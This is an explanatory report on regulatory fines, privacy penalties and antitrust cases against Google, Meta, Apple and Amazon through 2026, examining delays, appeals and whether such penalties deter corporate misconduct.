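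On July 18, 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.343 billion over its Android contracts. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to install its search engine and Chrome browser and promise not to sell devices with unapproved versions of Android. Google also shared advertising revenue with some manufacturers and network operators if they did not install a competing search service on an agreed range of devices. In September 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the finding on these revenue-share deals and cut the fine by 5%, to €4.125 billion.

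Google appealed again, but the EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, dismissed the appeal on July 2, 2026, according to the press release on its *Google Android* (2026) ruling. The court held that the Commission does not always have to work out what would have happened without the conduct, or show that the conduct could shut out a competitor as efficient as Google. Both points should make similar fines easier to defend. Over the eight years of the case, Google reduced its fine by about €218 million.

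They also delayed the payment. Alphabet paid $5.2 billion, including interest, in July 2026. The fine alone was about $4.7 billion at the exchange rate of the time, so eight years of interest added only about 10%. Over the same period, Alphabet's annual revenue almost tripled. The fine was 3.7% of its revenue in the year it was announced, but the payment, even with interest, was about 1.3% of its 2025 revenue.

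In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping results. The courts upheld the full fine, and Google paid $3.0 billion in 2024, according to Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies*. Competitors can also sue for damages, relying on the Commission's finding that Google broke the law. In July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded one of them, the price-comparison service PriceRunner, about $2.1 billion plus interest and costs. Alphabet has appealed. If the award survives, a single competitor will receive close to the amount of the original fine.

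In March 2019 the European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over its AdSense contracts with websites that carried its search advertisements. The General Court annulled the entire fine in September 2024 because the Commission had not properly assessed how long the contracts tied those websites to Google. The Commission's appeal was still pending in July 2026.

The €2.95 billion advertising fine is now at an early stage of the same process. Google called the fine unjustified, appealed in November 2025, and gave the Commission bank guarantees instead of cash. The guarantees ensure that the fine will be paid if Google loses, but Google can use the money in the meantime.

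Some fines imposed by national authorities have shrunk much more. A Paris court cut Apple's €1.1 billion fine by about two-thirds, and Amazon's Italian fine fell by about a third.

Such reductions make it hard to give a total for Europe. In the Axios article *Big Tech's regulatory reckoning crosses the Atlantic*, Fischer (2026) puts European fines on US technology companies at "well over $15 billion" in a decade. Fischer also says that the states' settlement with Meta exceeds all of them combined, but this appears to be wrong. Excluding Microsoft's 2013 fine, the European fines in the table total about €19.6 billion as announced. The reductions so far bring that to about €17 billion, or roughly $19 billion, which is still more than the most that Meta would pay.

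Alphabet has reported two payments, for the Shopping and Android fines, totaling $8.2 billion. Several of the other large fines were still under appeal when Fischer made the comparison, so the authorities may not have collected them.

US settlements can bring in money faster, as Amazon's did, because a company that settles gives up its right to appeal. But settlements that need a court's approval can also take years. Google agreed in September 2023 to settle with the states over its Play Store and put the money in escrow in May 2024, but in July 2026 the settlement still did not have final approval.

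### Privacy fines under the GDPR

The GDPR took effect in 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue. The authority in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads the case, so Ireland is responsible for Meta, Google and Apple, and Luxembourg is responsible for Amazon.

The largest GDPR fine on any of the five companies is the €1.2 billion that the Irish authority imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States without adequate protection. It was a little over a quarter of the legal maximum. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising, and Ireland fined Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn €310 million in 2024, also over advertising.

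Appeals also delay these payments. An Irish privacy fine becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it, so Meta does not have to pay while it contests the decision. A Luxembourg tribunal took until March 2025 to uphold Amazon's fine from July 2021.

### The Digital Markets Act

Competition cases are slow partly because the Commission must define a market, show that the company dominates it and prove that the conduct could harm competition. Under the DMA, which lists what gatekeepers must and must not do, the Commission only has to show that a gatekeeper broke one of the rules. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches.

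The fines so far have been tiny compared with those limits. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. On the same day it fined Meta €200 million for making users either accept personalized advertising or pay for a subscription. Both companies appealed. Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status on App Store* reports that Apple has since lost a separate General Court case over whether it counts as a gatekeeper. That ruling confirms that the DMA applies to Apple's app store and mobile operating system, but does not decide whether the fine stands.

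On July 23, 2026, Google became the third company fined under the DMA. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the fines were €460 million for favoring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers. The total is the largest against any company under the DMA, but it is only about 0.3% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. The Commission opened the investigations in March 2024, so even this faster procedure took more than two years, not counting any appeal.

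The fines came a day before the White House was expected to announce new tariffs, and after the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had warned the EU to stop penalizing American technology companies, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). It is unclear whether this pressure affected the amounts. The Commission says it based them on the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breaches.

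The threat of further penalties may matter more to Google than the fines themselves. The Commission gave the company 60 days to comply. If Google misses that deadline, the Commission can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily worldwide revenue, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). Based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $55 million a day, which would exceed the original fines in less than three weeks. The daily maximum for a continuing breach of an FTC order is about a thousandth of that.

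The Commission is also pursuing Meta under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On December 3, 2026, it issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) sets no fine, and Meta can still contest the finding. The maximum fine would be 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 figures. If the Commission is as cautious as it has been under the DMA, any fine will be a small fraction of that.

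## Do fines change what large technology companies do?

A fine deters a company only if the company expects it to cost more than breaking the law brings in. Fines in the billions of dollars can be large enough to do this, but there is little direct evidence that they have changed how large technology companies behave. In the best-documented case, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 FTC order, and since 2023 it has been fighting the agency over whether it needs a stricter order.

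### When a fine deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an economic choice that people make when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, expressed the same idea as an inequality. Someone who cares only about the average outcome breaks the law if the gain exceeds p × F, where F is the fine and p is the chance of having to pay it.

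This basic model leaves out delay, which matters a great deal in technology cases. A company can invest the money until it has to pay, so a later fine costs it less. If the company earns a return of r per year and pays after t years, the fine deters when

p × F / (1 + r)^t > G

where G is the gain from breaking the law.

Suppose a company can gain $1 billion today by deceiving its users. It expects a one-in-four chance of a fine, which it would pay in five years, and it earns 10% a year on its money. At that rate, money grows by a factor of about 1.61 in five years, so the fine has to exceed $1 billion × 1.61 / 0.25, or about $6.4 billion, to outweigh the gain. A $2 billion fine is twice the gain, but its expected cost today is only about $310 million.

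In this example, the low chance of a fine raises the threshold more than the delay does. If the authorities acted immediately but still caught only one offender in four, the threshold would be $4 billion. If they still took five years but caught half of all offenders, it would be $3.2 billion.

Polinsky and Shavell recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of being caught, so that a company goes ahead only if its gain exceeds the harm it does. They also show that a government should tolerate some offenses, because catching everybody costs too much. A very large fine can deter less than its size suggests, because juries may become less willing to convict and offenders may put more effort into hiding what they did.

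The formula is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know the gain, and even the company can only guess at p. But it shows what to look for in a real case.

### Facebook's 2012 order and the $5 billion penalty

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy. Among other things, the company had told them that outside apps could see only the data they needed to work, when the apps could see nearly all of users' personal data. Facebook settled, and the resulting order became final in August 2012. It banned further misrepresentations and required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings, run a privacy program, and have an outside firm assess the program every two years. Facebook paid no fine because this was a first offense.

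According to the FTC, Facebook broke the order within months. Its main privacy page had warned that information shared with friends could also reach the apps those friends used. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the warning and kept sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop giving developers data about users' friends, but told developers with existing apps that they could keep getting it for another year. The FTC alleged that some of this sharing lasted until at least June 2018.

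One such app harvested data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after press reports about the firm. Chopra (2019) pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy program during the violations.

Facebook removed the warning about six and a half years before the $5 billion penalty was announced in July 2019. At a 10% annual return, that penalty was worth about $2.7 billion in late 2012. If Facebook had then seen a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected penalty would have been about $670 million, enough to outweigh any smaller gain. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect of the delay, because Facebook's gains also came over several years.

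But in 2012 Facebook had no reason to expect a $5 billion fine. The previous record for breaking an FTC order was Google's $22.5 million, according to TechFreedom, and Facebook's fine was more than 200 times as large. So Facebook's conduct before 2019 suggests that an order doesn't deter much when nobody expects a large fine for breaking it. It is poor evidence that fines in the billions don't work.

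The settlement also replaced the 2012 order with a 20-year order that imposed many new duties. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy program complied with the order, and he could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The outside assessor had to gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on management's word, and the FTC could remove the assessor. The order also barred Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if it had collected them for account security.

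### Was $5 billion enough?

The FTC approved its settlement with Facebook by three votes to two, with the Republican commissioners in favor and the Democrats against (Common Dreams, 2019). The chairman, Joe Simons, defended the size of the penalty and the new duties as unprecedented. The penalty was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty worldwide. He said the more important aim was to change Facebook's "entire privacy culture" and make further violations less likely.

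Chopra, one of the two dissenters, thought the majority should instead have compared the penalty with Facebook's gain, of which it had cited no analysis. In the 2012 Google case, the FTC had estimated the company's gain at $4 million or less, so the $22.5 million penalty was more than five times the gain. Ignoring delay, a penalty that many times the gain deters a company that sees at least an 18% chance of paying it. For $5 billion to be the same multiple, Facebook's gain would have to be below $900 million, but Chopra believed it was well above $5 billion.

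Chopra's argument about method is convincing, but his dissent didn't estimate the gain either. He argued, plausibly, that many users would have restricted their data if they had known how, which would have made Facebook less attractive to developers and shareholders.

In his dissent, Chopra also dismissed most of the new duties as paperwork. Facebook had to document privacy risks, but it could still decide which risks were acceptable. Chopra compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of ordering them to install seatbelts. The settlement released Facebook from all claims that it had broken the 2012 order, including claims over violations the FTC had not yet discovered.

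The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, would have preferred to take Facebook to court, according to MIT Technology Review. Chopra was also ready for a trial, though he conceded that the outcome would be uncertain. Part of that plan would probably have failed, because Chopra hoped to recover Facebook's gains under Section 13(b), a power that the FTC lost in 2021. The agency could still have sought civil penalties.

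Facebook told investors in April 2019 that it expected to lose between $3 billion and $5 billion in the case, so its share price already reflected much of the cost when news of the fine leaked. The price rose after the leak, and critics took this as proof that the fine was too small. But the rise suggests that investors had feared something worse, perhaps limits on how the company used data. It doesn't show whether managers became more careful.

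### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

The new order did improve detection. In 2023 the FTC cited the outside assessor's report of deficiencies in how Facebook, by then called Meta, was carrying out the settlement. The agency proposed temporarily pausing new features and limiting the use of minors' data, according to the appeals judge Randolph (2025) in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that the agency also alleged that glitches in a Meta product had violated children's privacy law.

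The commissioners voted 3–0 for the proposal. But one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the limits on minors' data were closely enough related to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. The weak connection was a serious problem for the proposal because the original case was mainly about apps and misleading privacy settings. An agency that can rewrite a settlement to cover other conduct also gives companies less reason to settle.

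Meta did not answer the proposal at the FTC. Instead, it asked the federal court that had approved the settlement to stop the agency, arguing that only the court could change the terms. The dispute then went back and forth:

- In November 2023 the district judge, Timothy Kelly, ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's proceeding. Meta promised to keep fighting what it called an "unlawful attempt to unilaterally rewrite our agreement," according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*.
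- In March 2024 an appeals court refused to delay the FTC's work while Meta appealed, as Mehrotra (2024), in *Meta dinged as appeals court rules against delaying FTC reexamination*, reported.
- In November 2024 Meta's lawyer told the commissioners that the company had agreed to possible modifications in the 2012 order but not in its replacement, according to a transcript from the FTC (2024).
- In January 2025 the commissioners rejected that argument in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025).
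- In May 2025 the appeals court overturned Kelly's ruling. It held that the detailed terms were part of the court's own order, and sent the case back for Kelly to consider Meta's claims.

In November 2026 Meta and the FTC were still arguing in front of Kelly about who controls the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Meta has brought a separate constitutional challenge. Three and a half years after the FTC proposed a tighter order, it is not in force, and no court has decided whether Meta broke the existing one.

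So the assessor seems to have worked better under the second order than under the first, but its findings have not yet led to a sanction. When Kelly approved the settlement in 2020, he warned that further violations would bring a harsher penalty. The long dispute weakens that warning, because a penalty delayed for years costs less and may never be imposed.

### What studies of fines measure

Much of the research on corporate penalties uses share prices, which are public and react quickly. An event study compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price that wider market movements would predict. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The researchers subtracted the penalties and the effect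 of correcting the accounts from the fall in market value, and attributed the remaining loss, which was more than 7.5 times the penalties, to lost reputation.

False accounts deceive the investors who set the share price, so privacy violations may not bring the same heavy losses on top of a modest fine. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied penalties that British financial authorities had announced. It found reputational losses nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but no such losses when it had harmed third parties.

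This may help explain why privacy fines often do little to a platform's share price. Facebook's paying customers are mainly advertisers, and Chopra argued that the violations gave them better targeting. If he was right, investors had little reason to expect advertisers to leave. The two studies cover financial misconduct, though, so applying them to technology companies takes some guesswork. Event studies also measure investors' expectations about profits, and a company can lose market value without changing its conduct.

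A study of the GDPR comes closer to measuring conduct. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU users. Overall use had recovered by the end of the year, but use of advertising suppliers, the category regulators were watching most closely, remained lower.

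Becker's theory would predict this pattern if websites first feared enforcement and then relaxed where it seemed unlikely. But the study measured the effect of a new law before any large technology company had received a big fine under it, so it can't isolate the effect of fines. It also provides little evidence about how the largest companies themselves behaved. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and Google and Facebook gained relative share.

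Repeat offenses are another possible measure. Google, Facebook and Twitter all accepted FTC privacy orders in 2011 or 2012, and all later paid penalties for violating them. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising. The original orders carried no fines, so these cases are a better test of orders than of fines. Even as evidence about orders they are limited, because the companies were under closer supervision than others, which made further violations easier to find. There is also no comparison group of similar companies without orders, and no record of the violations that the orders prevented.

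### Deletion, auditors and personal liability

An order to delete data, or a model trained on it, takes away what the company gained, and no one has to estimate what that was worth. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. Because this was a first offense, the FTC would have lacked a sanction without the deletion order.

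The threat of deletion is greatest when a model is expensive to replace and still earns money. A company that has already moved on to a newer model loses little by deleting the old one, unless the order also covers later models built from the same data. The company also keeps whatever it earned from the model before deleting it.

Deletion also depends on good records. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised to investigate apps that had taken large amounts of data. In 2026, a New Mexico judge found that Facebook had known it could not enforce deletion, largely because it had kept poor records and failed to vet developers (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*).

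Outside auditors raise the chance of detecting violations, but the company usually pays them. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited Facebook under the first order and failed to stop the violations, which suggests that an audit alone isn't enough. The second order gave the assessor more independence, but Chopra objected that it still set no benchmark for an effective privacy program. It is much easier to check whether a company obeys a ban on using security phone numbers for advertising than whether its privacy program is effective.

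Conduct orders can also be delayed. In a separate child-safety case, a New Mexico court imposed a five-year order on Meta in August 2026, but the five years stop running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, according to overturned's *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion*. Agencies sometimes agree to give up orders, too. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to approve an FTC settlement with TikTok that would have canceled an earlier consent order, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

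Personal liability puts the penalty on the people who make the decisions. Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, while the executives responsible may keep the bonuses they earned from the violation. In 2019 Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of Facebook's votes but owned a smaller share of the company, so other shareholders bore most of the cost of decisions they could not block.

FTC orders require a company's officers to take all reasonable steps to ensure that it complies. Chopra noted that the agency had previously made officers pay penalties even when the original order did not name them. But the 2019 settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from such claims, and the majority cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg. The same day, the FTC announced a case against Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive. Chopra called this unequal treatment, because the FTC routinely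 investigates and charges the heads of small firms.

Still, the threat of personal ruin may lead an executive to reject a useful product because of a remote legal risk. Most people fear a large loss more than its average cost would justify, and Polinsky and Shavell show that a smaller fine is then usually enough. They also recommend prison only when the largest possible fine is too small to deter, because prison costs the state money and harms the prisoner.

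### Are fines just a cost of doing business?

Many critics believe that large technology companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. In 2019 the advocacy group Free Press said Facebook's penalty amounted to one month of earnings, according to the Benton Institute's *Reactions to FTC's $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations*. The penalty was about one month of revenue, but closer to three months of profit. Fortune (2026) compared the $942 million that Meta owed in New Mexico's child-safety case with its annual profit of about $60 billion, and noted that investors seemed unconcerned by the ruling.

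But neither comparison includes the gain from the violation. Google's $22.5 million penalty was trivial for the company, but the FTC estimated that it exceeded what Google gained from the violation. The critics' argument is stronger when a violation supports the company's main source of income, as Chopra argued Facebook's did.

Besides any fine, companies pay lawyers, and senior managers have to spend time on documents and testimony. These burdens are hard to measure, and legal spending can pay for itself if it delays or reduces a penalty.

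Follow-on lawsuits are a stronger reply. After the $5 billion penalty, Meta paid $725 million to settle a class action over Cambridge Analytica, and its 2026 settlement with the states included another $459 million over the scandal, according to Smalley. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading users, with 15% annual interest until it pays. If that ruling survives, the total, including the original penalty, will be more than six times that penalty. The interest would add $3.75 billion in the first year, removing the usual benefit of delaying payment.

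These later costs probably could not have done much to deter Facebook, because the New Mexico ruling came more than eight years after the scandal broke and few managers in 2012 could have foreseen it. The ruling may have more influence on what companies do now, including companies that were not involved.

The ruling also illustrates the opposite worry, that excessive penalties will discourage lawful products. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury found 43,899,720 violations, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000. The judge cut the resulting maximum of about $219 billion to $25 billion, which is still about $12,000 for each of New Mexico's roughly 2.1 million residents. By comparison, Meta's 2025 revenue would have been only about $600 per American even if all of it had come from the United States. Meta plans to appeal and says the ruling makes it "all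 but impossible" to do business in the state.

Meta has an interest in saying so, and the judge found its violations willful. The worry is more serious for companies trying to obey a vague law. Suppose a company expects a new product to earn $500 million and believes it is lawful, but sees a 5% chance that a court will disagree. A possible fine of $2 billion has an expected cost of $100 million, so the company goes ahead. If the fine could be $25 billion, the expected cost rises to $1.25 billion, and the company drops a product that was probably lawful. Clearer rules would reduce this problem without lowering the penalties for deliberate deception.

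## What has antitrust enforcement achieved against large technology companies?

Since 2024 the US government has won two monopoly cases against Google and lost one against Meta. Its cases against Amazon and Apple have not yet reached trial. None of these five cases has produced a fine or a break-up. Judges in the Google cases ordered the company to change how it does business, but the orders came more than a decade after the illegal conduct began.

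### Who gets money in an antitrust case

The Sherman Act lets the Justice Department ask a court to "prevent and restrain" violations, so a civil case ends with an order about future conduct. The order may ban a practice, require the company to share data, or make it sell part of its business. The department can seek a fine only in a criminal case, where the usual maximum for a corporation is $100 million. It brings most criminal cases against secret price-fixing cartels. Criminal charges are hard to justify over a dominant company's contracts because it is often debatable whether they are lawful until a judge rules.

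Private plaintiffs can claim three times their loss, plus lawyers' fees, and states can claim triple damages for their residents. If a monopolist overcharges its customers by $1 billion, a successful government suit stops the overcharging but leaves the company with the $1 billion, while customers who sue and win can collect $3 billion. In the basic model of deterrence, triple damages make up for a one-in-three chance of having to pay. But plaintiffs can generally recover only what they lost in the four years before they sued, and a monopoly can last much longer.

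Private plaintiffs can also build on a government victory. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers are suing Google in New York over its advertising technology. They argue that the government's win against Google is strong and that the company's appeal should not delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

### Google search

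The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default, including more than $26 billion in 2021. The contracts also kept other search engines from getting the user queries they needed to improve their results.

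The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop nearly all payments for distribution and share data with competitors. If competition had not improved after five years, Google might also have had to sell its Android operating system. Google offered only to give up exclusive contracts for three years.

Mehta's September 2025 decision (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025) fell between the two proposals. For six years, Google may not make exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini chatbot app. It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and supply them with search results and advertisements while they develop their own. But it keeps Chrome and Android, and it can still pay to be the default.

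Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome because he could not find that Google's illegal contracts had contributed enough to its dominance. Google had built a good product, and owning a browser was not the violation. The case also concerned only the US market, while more than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States.

The payment ban was a harder decision. Mehta accepted that it might open the market, but Apple and others would probably have kept Google as the default without payment because it was the best search engine, saving Google tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the payments could put it out of business.

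AI chatbots also counted against the ban. At the 2023 trial, no witness described them as a near-term threat to search engines, and Microsoft's chief executive called search the "biggest no fly zone" for investors. By 2025, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could compete with Google. Mehta hoped Google could no longer simply outbid everyone for distribution, and he was wary of handicapping it in a competitive new market.

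The same development also led him to extend the order to Gemini, so that Google could not use its power in search to dominate chatbots as well. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) settled the details and named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble requalifying for Google's data each year. So a case about search contracts may end up helping AI developers more than traditional search engines.

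Mehta's reasoning depends on a forecast, and he admitted that forecasting is not a judge's strength. He also conceded that continued payments could weaken his other remedies, and said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover.

Both sides have appealed. The states argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding and argues that competition on the merits is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, and are still arguing in Mehta's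 court about how to carry out his order.

### Google advertising technology

In January 2023 the Justice Department and eight states sued Google over the tools that web publishers use to sell advertising space. Publishers use an ad server to manage their space and an exchange to auction it. Google owned a leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two together by forcing publishers to use DFP to get full access to the advertisers on AdX.

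The government asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and publish the code that decides DFP's auctions. If that failed to restore competition, Google would have to sell the rest of DFP too. On September 2, 2026, she rejected all three proposals but accepted most of the proposed rules on conduct (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Google must connect both products to Prebid, a free alternative system for auctioning ad space, and AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) also lists requirements to share data and a ban on favoring Google's own products in bidding.

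The Justice Department called the ruling a significant victory but did not rule out appealing the refusal to break up Google. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks both judges recognized illegal conduct and then left Google with the means to repeat it. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that had filed briefs supporting the government. He cites the Supreme Court, which in 1961 called selling off assets the most effective antitrust remedy.

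Mehta had distinguished that decision because it concerned a company that had bought another's shares, and a court can undo a purchase more naturally than it can split up a product built in-house. This reasoning fits Chrome well, since Google built it, but is less convincing for advertising, because Google acquired DFP and AdX when it bought DoubleClick in 2008. Even so, separating them after 18 years of integration would be difficult.

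### How a changing market defeated the case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, alleging that it had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to eliminate potential competitors. The agency wanted Meta to sell both. It had reviewed the Instagram deal at the time and let it go ahead.

To prove that Meta had a monopoly, the FTC first had to show which products competed with Meta's. It defined a market for "personal social networking services," meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. This market included Snapchat as Meta's main competitor but excluded TikTok and YouTube.

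This definition mattered a great deal because courts rarely find a monopoly when a company's share is below half. If Americans spent 80 million hours a day on Meta's apps, 20 million on Snapchat and 100 million on TikTok and YouTube combined, Meta would have 80% of the FTC's market but only 40% of a market that also included TikTok and YouTube.

During the five years of the case, Meta's apps became much more like TikTok. Users spent more time watching short videos that an algorithm chose from strangers' posts. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that TikTok and YouTube now belonged in the same market as Meta's apps and that the FTC had not shown that Meta held a monopoly, since adding TikTok alone was enough to defeat the claim.

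Judge Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta held a monopoly at the time of judgment, not just in 2012 or 2020. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b), the provision at issue in its 2021 defeat over refunds, and he based the requirement on the provision's words "is violating, or is about to violate."

The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive its monopoly case against Meta. Meta responds that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Those figures show how the apps changed, but Meta decides what its feeds contain. They also don't show whether users would have had better or cheaper choices if Instagram had stayed independent. TikTok's success may make a break-up less necessary today, but it doesn't help users or advertisers who had fewer choices before TikTok succeeded.

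### Amazon and Apple

In September 2023 the FTC and 17 states accused Amazon of punishing sellers who offered lower prices on other websites and pressuring them to use its warehouses and delivery service. Amazon says its practices keep prices low for customers. The judge moved the trial from October 2026 to February 2027. Until 2019, Amazon's contracts openly banned sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere, so any remedy will come at least eight years after some of the conduct.

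The Justice Department and 16 state and district attorneys general sued Apple in March 2024. They allege that Apple protects the iPhone from competition by restricting other companies' products that would make it easier to switch phones, including messaging apps, digital wallets and smartwatches. Apple argues that these restrictions protect privacy and security. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case.

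| Case | Filed | Ruling | Remedy | Position in December 2026 | Years from conduct to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | Google lost, August 2024 | Limits on contracts, data sharing; no break-up | Both sides have appealed | More than 11 |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | Google lost, April 2025 | Links to competing tools, data sharing; no break-up | Google is appealing; government may appeal | More than 11 |
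| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | Meta won, November 2025 | None | FTC has appealed | None after 14 |
| FTC v. Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | None yet | Awaiting trial | None after at least 7 |
| United States v. Apple | March 2024 | None yet | None yet | Awaiting trial | None after up to 16 |

For Apple, the table counts from 2010, the year of the first episode described in the government's complaint. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the agencies' record at 0–3 in trying to break up large technology companies.

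### What the Google Play settlement pays each user

States can win money for consumers in antitrust cases, though each person may get very little. In 2021 states sued Google for monopolizing the distribution of Android apps and the processing of payments inside them. They alleged that Google had paid developers not to launch competing app stores and had made it hard to install apps from elsewhere. Google agreed to settle for $700 million.

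The states get $70 million. The other $630 million, minus costs and fees, goes to people who bought apps or made in-app purchases between August 2016 and September 2023. Each will receive at least $2, according to the State Attorneys General, and people who spent more may get more. If 100 million people qualify, the average will be $6.30 before costs and fees.

Google charged developers a commission of up to 30%. Someone who spent $300 on apps over those seven years could have paid up to $90 of that commission through higher prices. If competition would have cut the commission by a third, that person lost up to $30, and triple damages would be up to $90. The settlement is likely to return only a small part of that.

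The states agreed to the deal in principle in September 2023. Three months later, a jury in a separate case brought by the game developer Epic unanimously found that Google had broken antitrust law, Delaware Business Now reported. If the states had waited for that verdict, they might have obtained more, but they could also have lost at trial.

The settlement's other terms may be worth more to some users than the payment. For at least five years, developers can use other billing systems and offer lower prices to customers who pay that way. A customer who saves 5% on purchases of $100 a year would save $25 over five years. But developers may keep the savings.

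### Do slow cases still restrain companies?

An antitrust case can change a company's conduct before it ends. By the time Mehta considered remedies, Google said it had already removed the exclusionary terms from its contracts. It also offered not to make exclusive deals for Gemini on Android phones, so the search case was limiting its conduct in the chatbot market before any order took effect. The Justice Department, which has an interest in taking credit, said Google's executives made new concessions while testifying in the advertising case.

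A common argument is that the government's 1998 case against Microsoft made the company cautious enough for Google to grow. This is plausible, but nobody can know how Microsoft would have behaved without the case.

Neither Google judgment makes the company repay its monopoly profits. Mehta found in September 2025 that no competitor had taken market share from Google since the 2023 trial, even though Google had loosened its contracts. By then, other search engines had spent more than a decade without the data they needed to improve. The Meta case is even more worrying for deterrence, because a company that buys a competitor may escape a break-up if the market changes before the judge rules.

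The evidence suggests that slow cases can stop particular practices, especially when a company wants to look cooperative in court. There is much less evidence that they restore lost competition. Enforcers would probably need to act before a market settles to do that, but that is also when it is hardest to prove which company will dominate.

### Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

The FTC tried to examine AI early. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. AI developers need enormous computing power, and cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in them. In return, the developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

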